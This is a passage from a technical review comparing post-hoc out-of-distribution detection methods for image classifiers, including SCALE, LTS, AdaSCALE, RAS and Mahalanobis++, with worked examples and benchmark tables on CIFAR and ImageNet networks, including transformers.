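SCALE's exponential always gives a larger factor than LTS's square, and Djurisic and colleagues call the exponential the more aggressive choice. But AUROC depends on how images rank, so the ratio between two images' factors is what matters. If r rises from 1 to 2, the LTS factor quadruples, while the SCALE factor grows only 2.7 times. If r rises from 4 to 5, the LTS factor grows 1.6 times and the SCALE factor again grows 2.7 times. Squaring therefore gives differences in r more weight than the exponential does when r is below about 2, and less above that.

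Since the energy of strongly scaled logits is close to the max logit, as Kim and colleagues showed, LTS ranks images by roughly

2 log(r) + log(max logit),

where SCALE uses r + log(max logit). For the two ten-feature images from the SCALE example, with r = 2.5 and r = 1.43, the LTS factors are 6.25 and 2.04. Image A's factor is 3.1 times image B's, compared with 2.9 times under SCALE, so the two methods treat this pair almost identically.

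The LTS and SCALE factors differ more when only a few features count as largest. With the top 5%, r can be as high as 20, which gives a factor of 400 in LTS and about 485 million in SCALE. The rectified-Gaussian model from the SCALE paper gives a more typical case. For images with μ/σ of 1 and 0.5, raising p from 0.85 to 0.95 increases the ratio of their SCALE factors from 1.8 to 5.1, but the ratio of their LTS factors only from 1.6 to 1.7. The LTS ratio changes little because raising the percentile multiplies every image's r by nearly the same number, which cancels when one squared r is divided by another.

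This could explain why the two methods prefer different percentiles. In Xu and colleagues' tests on an ImageNet ResNet-50, SCALE's near-OOD AUROC fell sharply at p = 0.95. Djurisic and colleagues varied the share of largest features from 50% to 1% and recommend 5% for all their networks, including DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They seem to have chosen this value using the same OOD datasets they report results on, but keeping one value everywhere limits how much they could overfit.

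### LTS on the six-dataset CIFAR suite

For CIFAR, Djurisic and colleagues used the same DenseNet-101 set-up and six OOD datasets as the ASH and SCALE papers. Each cell gives FPR@95 followed by AUROC.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.73% / 92.46% | 80.13% / 74.36% |
| Energy | 26.55% / 94.57% | 68.45% / 81.19% |
| SCALE | 12.57% / 97.27% | 38.99% / 90.74% |
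| LTS | 12.13% / 97.40% | 37.55% / 90.78% |

LTS raises AUROC over softmax confidence by 4.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.4 points on CIFAR-100. As with SCALE, much of this gain comes from switching from softmax confidence to the energy score. LTS leads SCALE by only 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on CIFAR-100, which is too small to be meaningful without repeated training runs.

The lead looks much larger in the paper's detailed CIFAR-100 results, which list an average FPR@95 of 44.46% and AUROC of 85.67% for SCALE. The summary lists 38.99% and 90.74%, which match the figures Xu and colleagues published. Much of the discrepancy comes from Places365, where SCALE's AUROC is 54.65% in the detailed results and 72.66% in Xu and colleagues' paper.

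LTS, like SCALE, does poorly on Places365. On the CIFAR-100 network, it has an FPR@95 of 85.84% and an AUROC of 71.41%, both worse than the 82.55% and 74.31% of softmax confidence. On four of the other five datasets, LTS raises AUROC by more than 20 points, with the largest gain on iSUN, from 70.17% to 93.02%. Squaring the ratio and moving the factor to the logits evidently doesn't fix the weakness on Places365, which suggests that the ratio itself causes it.

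With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, LTS and SCALE again give nearly the same results, with near-OOD AUROCs of 81.35% and 81.36%. An exception is MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, on which LTS has an average FPR@95 of 32.65% over four OOD datasets, compared with 38.04% for SCALE.

Djurisic and colleagues also combined LTS with ReAct by computing r first, then clipping the features and scaling the resulting logits. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, this cut ReAct's average FPR@95 from 30.72% to 19.74%. But LTS alone achieves 19.92%, so clipping adds almost nothing once the logits are scaled. On MobileNetV2, the combination does slightly worse than LTS alone.

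### AdaSCALE: measuring how stable the largest features are

Sudarshan Regmi, who also led the work on T2FNorm, presented *AdaSCALE* at ICML 2026. The method is based on the idea that a network responds to familiar images with stable, learned patterns of features. Unfamiliar images can also produce large features, but largely by accident, so a small change to the image shifts these features more than it would for a familiar image.

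Regmi's measurements on an ImageNet ResNet-50 support this. After a small perturbation, the largest features shifted more for OOD images than for ID images. The gap persisted in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations, where the average OOD shift ranged from 1.14 times the ID shift for iNaturalist, a far-OOD set, to 1.78 times for SSB-hard, a near-OOD set. Instability could therefore help with images that the existing signals handle poorly.

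AdaSCALE turns this instability into a percentile as follows. D and M are labels for the shift and the correction term.

1. **Choose what to perturb.** Compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to every colour value in the image, and select the 5% of values with the smallest gradients. These have the least influence on the prediction.
2. **Perturb the image.** Change each selected value by 0.5 in the direction that would raise the logit, and run the network again.
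3. **Measure the shift.** Take the largest 1% of the original features and add up how far each one moved, ignoring direction. The sum is D.
4. **Compute the correction.** Take the largest 5% of the original features and add up their new values, counting negative ones as zero. The sum is M.
5. **Combine them.** The estimate of how OOD the image looks is 10D + M.
6. **Compare with ID images.** Let F be the share of ID validation images whose estimate is no higher than this one.
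7. **Set the percentile.** Use p = p_min + (1 − F)(p_max − p_min).
8. **Scale and score.** Compute r with this percentile, apply the factor, and take the energy score.

AdaSCALE has two variants. AdaSCALE-A multiplies the features by exp(r), as SCALE does, and AdaSCALE-L multiplies the logits by r², as LTS does. Regmi describes both as preserving accuracy, but only AdaSCALE-L guarantees the same predicted class when the biases differ.

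Suppose p_min is 60 and p_max is 80. A stable image has D = 0.5 and M = 9, so its estimate is 14. If 30% of the validation images have an estimate of 14 or less, its percentile is 60 + 0.7 × 20 = 74. An unstable image has D = 1.2 and M = 7, so its estimate is 19. If 90% of the validation images have an estimate of 19 or less, its percentile is 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 62.

A higher percentile leaves fewer features in Q_p, so r rises. For the ten-feature image A, with features (4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0), r is 2.5 at the 80th percentile and the AdaSCALE-A factor is 12.2, as in SCALE. At the 60th percentile, Q_p includes the top four features, so r falls to 20/14 = 1.43 and the factor to 4.2. An image with these features can therefore get either factor, depending on how stable the features are.

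The permitted percentile range determines how much the shift can affect the scaling factor. Regmi used percentiles of 80 to 85 for the ImageNet ResNet-50 but 60 to 95 for AdaSCALE-A on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet. In the rectified-Gaussian model with μ/σ = 1, the first range can change an image's factor by up to 1.8 times and the second by almost 300 times. The model is crude, but it suggests that stability could easily outweigh the size of the logits when the range is wider.

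### What the correction term does

The correction M counteracts the shift because it tends to be larger for ID images, and adding it makes an image look more OOD. Regmi includes it because the shift varies a lot between images and could lead to overconfident scaling.

However, the paper's worked example contradicts the method. In that example, an OOD image with a very large shift gets a very large scaling factor, which overwhelms the information in the logits. But under the percentile formula, a large shift produces a low percentile and therefore a small scaling factor.

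In practice, adding the term raised AdaSCALE-A's average AUROC across eight ImageNet networks from 78.1% to 80.5% on near-OOD data and from 89.2% to 92.7% on far-OOD data. On the ResNet-50 alone, the gains were only about 1.2 and 0.4 points. A possible explanation is that M gives smaller factors to images whose largest features are already very large, much as ReAct clips such features.

The shift is still the more important of the two. When Regmi reduced its weight from 10 to 0.1 on the ResNet-50, near-OOD AUROC fell from 79.0% to 74.1%, about the same as SCALE's 74.2%. But the shift is a weak detector by itself, with an AUROC of 72.3% on near-OOD data and 68.1% on far-OOD data. It works best as a supplement to the feature ratio and the logits.

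### AdaSCALE on CIFAR

Regmi tested WideResNet-28-10 and DenseNet-101, with three training runs each, on the OpenOOD v1.5 datasets. All settings except the percentile range came from the ImageNet ResNet-50. The near-OOD averages below are calculated from the results for individual datasets. The first table gives AUROC.

| Network and ID data | OOD data | Softmax confidence | Energy | SCALE | LTS | AdaSCALE-A | AdaSCALE-L |
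|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Near | 89.1% | 88.9% | 88.4% | 87.5% | 90.3% | 89.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Far | 91.4% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Near | 89.0% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 90.1% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.3% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Near | 81.9% | 82.4% | 82.0% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
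| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Far | 79.1% | 80.7% | 82.7% | 84.4% | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Near | 78.6% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 79.9% | 80.2% | 80.1% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Far | 74.6% | 77.2% | 78.4% | 79.2% | 78.7% | 79.4% |

AdaSCALE-A has a higher AUROC than softmax confidence in every row, by 0.6 to 1.7 points on near-OOD data and 1.5 to 4.5 points on far-OOD data. On the DenseNet, SCALE provides most of this gain, and adapting the percentile adds at most 0.4 points. On the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where SCALE and LTS both do worse than softmax confidence on near-OOD images, AdaSCALE-A improves on SCALE by 1.8 points.

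The results for FPR@95 are less favourable.

| Network and ID data | OOD data | Softmax confidence | LTS | AdaSCALE-A | AdaSCALE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Near | 48.5% | 70.1% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Far | 35.4% | 48.5% | 33.1% | 33.6% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Near | 37.8% | 41.3% | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Far | 33.6% | 33.7% | 33.1% | 33.2% |
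| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Near | 52.8% | 59.2% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Far | 56.9% | 49.6% | 48.6% | 45.8% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Near | 58.5% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Far | 66.5% | 60.6% | 60.5% | 59.1% |

On near-OOD data, softmax confidence has a lower FPR@95 than AdaSCALE-A in three of the four cases. AdaSCALE evidently ranks typical pairs of images slightly better but gives low scores to some ID images. The improvement on far-OOD data is clear for CIFAR-100 and small for CIFAR-10.

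The paper's summary overstates AdaSCALE's advantage over LTS in far-OOD FPR@95 on CIFAR-100. It lists an average of 80.48% for LTS, but the results for the two networks average 55.07%, close to AdaSCALE-A's 54.53%.

Adapting the percentile helps with some far-OOD datasets and hurts with others. In all four combinations of network and training set, AdaSCALE-A had a higher AUROC than SCALE on SVHN and a lower one on MNIST. With the CIFAR-100 WideResNet, for example, AUROC rose from 85.6% to 89.2% on SVHN and fell from 84.7% to 81.7% on MNIST.

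Djurisic and colleagues, in the original LTS experiments, and Regmi both tested LTS on Textures using a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-100. Compared with softmax confidence, LTS raised AUROC by 21.7 points in the original experiments and by 3.7 in Regmi's. The architecture and OOD dataset are nominally the same, so the difference probably comes from how the networks were trained or how the percentile was chosen. Either way, a large gain on one checkpoint is weak evidence of a large gain on another, so independent comparisons such as Guglielmo and Masana's are important.

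### AdaSCALE on ImageNet

AdaSCALE's main result is a comparison with OptFS on ImageNet. OptFS divides the range of feature values into intervals and estimates a separate multiplier for each from training data. Regmi chose OptFS because it had generalised best across architectures. Each result gives FPR@95 followed by AUROC, averaged over six convolutional networks and two transformers.

| OOD data | OptFS | AdaSCALE-A | AdaSCALE-L |
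|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 71.91% / 73.88% | 61.17% / 80.50% | 62.00% / 80.18% |
| Far | 38.25% / 89.67% | 30.11% / 92.73% | 29.96% / 92.71% |

According to the abstract, AdaSCALE outperforms OptFS in average FPR@95 by 14.94% on near-OOD data and 21.67% on far-OOD data. These are relative reductions, and the absolute reductions are 10.7 points on near-OOD and 8.3 points on far-OOD data. The near-OOD figure is for AdaSCALE-A and the far-OOD figure is for AdaSCALE-L, but the two variants perform almost equally well.

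SCALE does better than OptFS on the ResNet-50, and AdaSCALE-A improves on SCALE, raising near-OOD AUROC from 74.2% to 79.0% and far-OOD AUROC from 95.4% to 96.1%. The near-OOD figures are lower than those in the SCALE paper because Regmi added a third dataset, ImageNet-O, on which softmax confidence has an AUROC of only 28.6%. Without ImageNet-O, the near-OOD averages are 76.0% for softmax confidence, 81.4% for SCALE and 84.4% for AdaSCALE-A. The 3.0-point gain over SCALE is still substantial, and much larger than the near-OOD gains on CIFAR.

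The results don't seem to depend on careful tuning of the percentile range. When Regmi fixed p_min at 60 and tuned only p_max, AdaSCALE-A's average near-OOD AUROC fell by 0.8 points on ImageNet and 0.2 on CIFAR-100.

### The cost of the extra signal

SCALE and LTS need only the forward pass that the classifier already makes. AdaSCALE needs a second forward pass for the perturbed image and, if it selects pixels by gradient, a backward pass. For this reason, Guglielmo and Masana kept it separate from the single-pass methods in their comparison. Regmi measured AdaSCALE's latency at 2.91 times that of SCALE.

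Choosing the pixels at random removes the need for a gradient and reduces the latency to 1.56 times SCALE's. Regmi states that the random version also avoids the additional forward pass, but measuring a shift requires running the perturbed image through the network.

Random selection works about as well. The table gives AUROC for AdaSCALE-A on the ImageNet ResNet-50, with SCALE for comparison.

| Colour values perturbed | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
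|---|---|---|
| 5% with the smallest gradients | 79.0% | 96.1% |
| 5% at random | 78.7% | 96.1% |
| 5% with the largest gradients | 75.8% | 95.4% |
| All | 73.1% | 95.0% |
| None (SCALE) | 74.2% | 95.4% |

Perturbing the most influential values loses most of the benefit, and perturbing the whole image does worse than SCALE. These changes probably disturb the features of ID images too, so stability no longer separates ID from OOD images. Perturbing a random 5% seems mild enough to avoid this and takes less computation, so it is the more sensible default, at least for this network.

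AdaSCALE also needs some ID images for its reference distribution, whereas SCALE and LTS need none once the percentile is fixed. It doesn't need many, since using 10 validation images instead of 5,000 lowered near-OOD AUROC on the ResNet-50 only from 79.0% to 78.5%.

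## Transformers and other networks with negative features

SCALE computes the ratio r = Q/Q_p by dividing the sum of all features by the sum of the largest ones. Only when no feature is negative does this ratio measure how widely activity is spread across the features. ResNets meet this condition, but many newer classifiers do not. Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate ImageNet models, and only two of them, a RegNet and a ResNet-152, have features that are never negative.

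### How cancellation breaks the ratio

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Before the final linear layer, it typically applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the features from each feature, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned multiplier and offset to each. If all the multipliers were equal and the offsets were zero, the features of every image would add up to zero, so r would also be zero. In practice the sum is not exactly zero, but it depends on how the positive and negative features cancel rather than on the overall level of activity.

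Suppose p = 0.8 and two images have ten features each:

- The ID image has (4, 3, 2, 2, 1, −1, −2, −2, −2, −2), with activity spread over all ten.
- The OOD image has (6, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, −5), with most of its activity in two large features.

SCALE should give the ID image the larger factor. The table shows the results for the original features, with negative features set to zero (as in LTS), and with absolute values.

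| Features used in the ratio | ID image: r and exp(r) | OOD image: r and exp(r) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3/7 = 0.43, factor 1.5 | 8/8 = 1.00, factor 2.7 |
| Negative ones set to zero | 12/7 = 1.71, factor 5.6 | 13/8 = 1.63, factor 5.1 |
| Absolute values | 21/7 = 3.00, factor 20.1 | 18/11 = 1.64, factor 5.1 |

With the original features, the negative half of the ID image's features cancels most of the positive half, and the OOD image gets the larger factor. Setting negative features to zero gives the ID image the larger factor, but only by a small margin, because it discards half of the ID image's activity and the OOD image's −5. Taking absolute values separates the two images clearly.

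The ratio can also be negative. If the four −2s in the ID image were −3s, Q would be −1 and the factor would be 0.87. SCALE would then shrink the image's logits, even though the image would be more active than before.

### SCALE on ten ImageNet classifiers

Kim and colleagues tested SCALE on ten ImageNet networks. The first three in the table have non-negative features. The other seven are five transformers (Swin-B, SwinV2-B, ViT-B/16, DeiT3-B and BEiTv2-B) and two convolutional networks without a final ReLU (ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B1). The figures are AUROCs averaged over two near-OOD datasets (SSB-hard and NINCO) and three far-OOD ones (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O).

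| Network | Softmax confidence | Max logit | Energy | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 84.0% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 81.2% | 84.5% | 84.3% | 90.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 79.0% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 86.7% |
| Swin-B | 79.3% | 72.2% | 64.2% | 63.6% |
| SwinV2-B | 81.8% | 78.1% | 72.8% | 51.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.6% | 77.1% | 72.1% | 68.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.3% | 73.8% | 57.6% | 64.3% |
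| DeiT3-B | 83.0% | 81.5% | 77.7% | 80.5% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 79.5% | 74.4% | 66.6% | 50.8% |
| BEiTv2-B | 83.8% | 81.5% | 78.7% | 66.8% |

SCALE beats softmax confidence by 7 to 9 points on the three networks with non-negative features and does worse than it on all the others. On SwinV2-B and EfficientNet-B1 it is barely better than chance. The EfficientNet result is surprising because the network's activation function, SiLU, never goes below about −0.28. Presumably many small negative values together distort the ratio.

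ASH-S, which also uses r, does even worse. *CORE* (2026) reports that ASH falls to near chance on an ImageNet ViT and attributes this to LayerNorm, which produces features without the sparsity that ASH depends on. In Kim and colleagues' tests, ASH-S had AUROCs between 20% and 27% on five of the seven networks, well below the 50% expected by chance.

The ratio causes only part of the loss, because energy alone already does worse than softmax confidence on these networks. On ViT-B/16, switching from softmax confidence to energy loses 8.6 points, and scaling loses another 3.7. On SwinV2-B, the losses are 8.9 and 21.6 points.

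Activation shaping can also fail on networks with non-negative features. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested a ResNet-50 with an ImageNet accuracy of 80.9%. On the same five OOD datasets, ASH-S had an FPR@95 of 80.3%, worse than the 72.0% for softmax confidence. On Kim and colleagues' ResNet-50, ASH-S had 40.2% and softmax confidence had 68.6%. Both networks end in a ReLU, so the difference probably comes from how they were trained. The published gains therefore may not apply to other ResNet-50 checkpoints.

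### Using absolute values

Kim and colleagues' first repair, the Absolute Fix, replaces every feature with its absolute value when computing the ratio:

r_abs = (sum of all |h_i|) / (sum of the |h_i| above their own p-th percentile).

The original signed features still go through the final layer, and only the scaling factor changes. For a ResNet, r_abs equals r.

The argument for the repair extends the one for ReLU networks, where OOD images tend to have a few very large features. On most of the networks with negative features, Kim and colleagues found that OOD images had more extreme values on both sides of zero. Heavier tails lower r_abs. At p = 0.95, features from a normal distribution centred on zero give an r_abs of about 6.8, whatever their scale. A Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, gives about 5.0. An image with normally distributed features would then have a factor about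 six times that of an image with Laplace-distributed features.

The measurements match the theory well on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, where r_abs is larger for ID images than for OOD images. They match poorly on DeiT3-B, where the fix visibly worsens the separation, and on BEiTv2-B, where the ID and OOD distributions of r_abs nearly coincide.

### The anti-coherence penalty

The second repair uses the final layer's weights. The top logit is a sum of terms, one for each feature multiplied by its weight for the predicted class (ignoring the bias). A term is positive if the feature and weight have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. Let C_p be the total of the positive terms and C_n the total size of the negative ones, so the top logit is C_p − C_n. Anti-coherence is the share of the activity that pulls the logit down:

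A = C_n / (C_p + C_n).

Suppose two images both have a top logit of 10. In one, the positive terms add up to 12 and the negative terms to −2, so A = 2/14 = 0.14. In the other, they add up to 30 and −20, so A = 20/50 = 0.4. The max logit is the same for both images, but a much larger share of the evidence in the second contradicts the prediction. Kim and colleagues found that A tends to be larger for OOD images on all the networks they examined.

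They subtract a multiple of A from the ratio r_abs and use the factor exp(r_abs − λA), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the two images have the same r_abs, the first image's factor is 2.2 times the second's with λ = 3, the value they used for the ResNets. It is 22 times the second's with λ = 12, which they used for ViT-B/16, Swin-B, SwinV2-B and ConvNeXt-B. They tried no value above 12, so a stronger penalty might work better on some of these networks.

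The method needs no training data or gradients, but it has two settings to tune, p and λ. Kim and colleagues chose them using the ID and OOD validation images from OpenOOD v1.5.

### What each repair adds

The next table gives average AUROCs on the same five OOD datasets. The last column is the Mahalanobis detector, which needs training data.

| Network | Softmax confidence | SCALE with ReLU | SCALE with absolute values | Absolute values and anti-coherence | Mahalanobis |
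|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 79.3% | 76.1% | 77.5% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| SwinV2-B | 81.8% | 76.7% | 81.1% | 85.1% | 88.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.6% | 78.7% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 86.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.3% | 79.6% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| DeiT3-B | 83.0% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 83.4% | 86.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 79.5% | 67.3% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| BEiTv2-B | 83.8% | 75.4% | 81.2% | 86.0% | 88.7% |

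The Absolute Fix raises SCALE's AUROC by 13 to 30 points on six of the seven networks and leaves it unchanged on DeiT3-B. It also beats the ReLU version on all seven, though by only 0.3 points on DeiT3-B.

These gains make the new ratio look more informative than it is. Any large factor makes the energy score nearly equal to the scaled max logit, so multiplying every image's logits by the same large constant would also raise the AUROC to about that of the max logit. Compared with the max logit, the Absolute Fix gains 2.9 to 7.7 points on five networks but loses 1.0 on DeiT3-B and 0.3 on BEiTv2-B. On BEiTv2-B, the fix seems to work only by removing a harmful factor.

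The Absolute Fix alone beats softmax confidence on only three of the seven networks. Adding the anti-coherence penalty gains another 1.3 to 5.8 points, and the combined method beats softmax confidence on all seven, though by just 0.4 points on DeiT3-B. On the three ReLU networks, where SCALE already works well, the penalty adds 0.3 to 0.6 points.

The averages also conceal a weakness on near-OOD images. The averages below are calculated from Kim and colleagues' results for individual datasets.

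| Network | Near-OOD, softmax confidence | Near-OOD, both repairs | Far-OOD, softmax confidence | Far-OOD, both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 74.9% | 74.0% | 82.3% | 89.5% |
| SwinV2-B | 77.1% | 76.3% | 84.8% | 90.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.6% | 73.0% | 85.3% | 89.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 91.1% |
| DeiT3-B | 76.9% | 75.8% | 87.1% | 88.6% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 74.7% | 70.7% | 82.7% | 90.4% |
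| BEiTv2-B | 77.6% | 76.6% | 87.9% | 92.3% |

On near-OOD data, the repaired method does worse than softmax confidence on six of the seven networks. Most of the shortfall comes from SSB-hard, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge the weakness. On ResNet-50, however, the method raises near-OOD AUROC from 76.1% to 82.0%. The repairs therefore make scaling a good far-OOD detector for these networks, but they don't reproduce the near-OOD gains it achieves on a ResNet.

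The repaired scaling method still trails methods that use training data. The Mahalanobis detector leads it by 0.9 to 3.9 points of AUROC on the seven networks. CADRef, which compares features with class averages separately for terms that support and oppose the prediction, reaches 89.5% on BEiTv2-B and 88.1% on ConvNeXt-B. On ResNet-50, however, the repaired scaling method scores highest at 90.7%, compared with 89.4% for CADRef and 66.6% for Mahalanobis. When training data is available, a distance-based detector is therefore the better choice for most of these transformers, while scaling is better for Kim and colleagues' ResNets.

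### Replacing the features with a fixed profile

Guglielmo and Masana's Ranked Activation Shift (RAS) avoids the ratio altogether. It has four steps:

1. Sort the features of each ID reference image by size, and average the sorted lists. The result is a reference profile containing the typical largest feature, the typical second largest, and so on.
2. Rank the features of a test image.
3. Replace the largest feature with the largest value in the profile, the second largest with the second value, and so on, keeping every feature in its original position.
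4. Pass the new features through the final layer and compute the energy score.

If the profile is (5, 2, 1, 0), images with features (0.5, 9, 0, 3) and (2, 20, 1, 4) both become (1, 5, 0, 2), because their features have the same order. After the replacement, every image has the same L1 norm, L2 norm and ratio r, so RAS discards the information that SCALE uses and keeps only the ranking of the features. RAS can handle negative features because sorting works for any sign.

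RAS has no setting to tune. It needs some ID images for the profile, but Guglielmo and Masana found that a few were enough to improve on plain energy, and that images from outside the training set worked too. In their tests, it took 6% longer than energy and changed classification accuracy by at most about 0.2 points.

The table gives their AUROCs, averaged over the OpenOOD v1.5 test sets.

| Training set and network | Energy | SCALE | RAS |
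|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.0% | 85.2% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.5% | 90.3% | 89.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.0% | 90.4% | 86.6% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8% | 59.1% | 83.8% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 69.4% | 60.1% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 59.4% | 65.2% | 84.9% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 72.4% | 68.6% | 81.5% |

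RAS improves on energy in every row, and the improvement is largest where features can be negative. Guglielmo and Masana's claim that RAS beats all the methods they compare it with except on the ImageNet ResNet-50 holds for FPR@95 but not for AUROC. By AUROC, SCALE also beats RAS on ImageNet-200, and ReAct slightly beats it on EfficientNet-B0. AdaSCALE-A has a higher AUROC than RAS on all five ImageNet networks, by about one point on the four with negative features and five on the ResNet-50.

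Kim and colleagues report AUROCs for energy similar to Guglielmo and Masana's on the networks both papers test, so the two papers' AUROCs can be roughly compared. Kim and colleagues' repaired scaling method scores 86.3% on ConvNeXt-B and 82.9% on ViT-B/16, slightly ahead of RAS on both. The FPR@95 figures are not comparable, probably because the papers define the metric in opposite ways. For softmax confidence on the ImageNet ResNet-50, Guglielmo and Masana report an FPR@95 of 57.1% and Kim and colleagues report 68.6%, although the AUROCs differ by only 0.3 points.

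Softmax confidence has an average AUROC of 89.8% for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78.6% for those trained on CIFAR-100. RAS is 0.4 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 points higher on CIFAR-100, but its FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 is worse, at 40.2% compared with 37.2% for softmax confidence.

The near-OOD results are mixed. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, RAS raised the energy score's AUROC by 1.0 point against CIFAR-100 but did not change it against TinyImageNet. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, RAS raised it by 1.3 points against TinyImageNet and lowered it by 1.5 against CIFAR-10.

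Guglielmo and Masana also split the method into two halves. One only lowers features above the profile, much as ReAct clips large features, and the other only raises features below it. On average, each half outperformed energy for all four OpenOOD training sets. On CIFAR-10, however, lowering alone gained 1.5 points, while the full method gained only 0.2. OOD images there tend to have weaker top features than ID images, so raising those features removes a useful difference.

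### Mahalanobis++: dividing by the norm

Müller and Hein reached a similar conclusion about transformers by studying a distance-based detector. The Mahalanobis detector computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around the class averages. For a test image with features h, it computes

distance = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

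for every class, and uses the smallest distance, with its sign reversed, as the score. The formula assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution and that all classes have the same covariance.

Under those assumptions, feature vectors from one class should have nearly equal lengths, because random variation averages out over hundreds of features. Müller and Hein found much larger differences in many ImageNet networks, both within and between classes. In a SwinV2-B, the distance closely followed the norm, so the detector tended to flag images with long feature vectors as OOD and accept those with short ones, whether or not they were actually OOD.

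They confirmed this by rescaling the features of OOD images without changing their direction. Doubling the features' length brought the FPR@95 to zero. At about half the original length, the detector accepted every OOD image, and it still did so when the features were all zero. A vector of zeros contains no evidence for any class, so accepting it is a clear failure.

Müller and Hein also measured the norm gap in a range of ImageNet networks. Natural OOD images from NINCO often had larger feature norms than ImageNet images, while noise and other simple synthetic images tended to have smaller ones. The NINCO result contradicts the assumption that OOD images have smaller norms, which underlies norm-based scores such as Park and colleagues' negative-aware norm. Müller and Hein suggest that such scores may require special training.

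Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its L2 norm, both when estimating the class averages and covariance and when scoring test images. Across 44 ImageNet networks and the same five OOD datasets that Kim and colleagues used, this normalization lowered average FPR@95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 52.7% for softmax confidence. The improvement was largest on networks with very uneven feature norms, such as a SwinV2-B also pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, where FPR@95 fell from 41.6% to 26.7%.

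Normalising also fixed the failure on simple images. With the same SwinV2-B, the original detector had an FPR@95 of at least 10% on 10 of 17 synthetic image types, while Mahalanobis++ stayed below 10% on all 17.

Three of the 44 networks did slightly worse after normalising. One was the ResNet-50 on which ASH-S failed, and the other two were ViTs trained with a particular combination of data augmentation and regularisation. Their norms were already fairly uniform, and the original distance did not depend on the norms. These exceptions support the explanation, since normalising should help only when differences in norm distort the distance.

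On eight CIFAR-100 networks, normalising lowered the average FPR@95 from 52.5% to 44.1%. The choice of network mattered more than the normalisation. FPR@95 fell from 79.5% to 72.9% on a ResNet-18 and from 25.5% to 18.6% on a small pretrained ViT. With softmax confidence, it was 80.6% on the ResNet-18 and 52.2% on the ViT.

Guglielmo and Masana found that replacing features with the RAS profile improved the Mahalanobis detector further. On a ConvNeXt, FPR@95 fell from 24.3% with normalised features to 22.1% with RAS. They report a far larger drop for the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, from 72.9% to 50.0%. The normalised figures match those of Müller and Hein, so the comparison isn't valid if the RAS figures use the other definition of FPR@95.

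### Why using and removing the norm can both help

A feature vector with a larger norm usually has a larger top logit, which makes the image look more like ID data. But it can also lie farther from its class average, which makes the image look more like OOD data.

Suppose a class has the average feature vector (10, 0) and the weight vector (1, 0), and the covariance is such that Mahalanobis distance is ordinary squared distance. An ID image has features (16, 0), and an OOD image has (6, 4). Their logits are 16 and 6, so the ID image's greater length helps the max logit detector separate them. Their squared distances from the class average are 36 and 32, so the same length makes the distance-based detector wrongly rank the OOD image as closer to the class. Dividing by the norm gives (1, 0) and (0.83, 0.55). The distance then ranks the images correctly because the ID image matches the class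 direction exactly.

The norm can cause errors with the max logit too. If the OOD image's features were three times as long in the same direction, at (18, 12), its logit of 18 would exceed the ID image's 16. Removing the norm would correct this error. Whether a detector should use the norm therefore depends on how the norm enters its score and on which images have longer features in that network.

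Guglielmo and Masana's energy scores show this trade-off in real networks. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, RAS barely changed the gap between the average scores for ImageNet and iNaturalist images, which went from 5.8 to 5.7, but it reduced the standard deviation from 4.4 to 3.1 for ImageNet and from 1.8 to 1.3 for iNaturalist. The groups overlapped less, and AUROC rose by 4.8 points. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 tested against SVHN, RAS also reduced the spread, but it narrowed the gap between the averages from 3.3 to 1.9, and AUROC fell by 3.0 points.

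## CIFAR and TinyImageNet results under a common protocol

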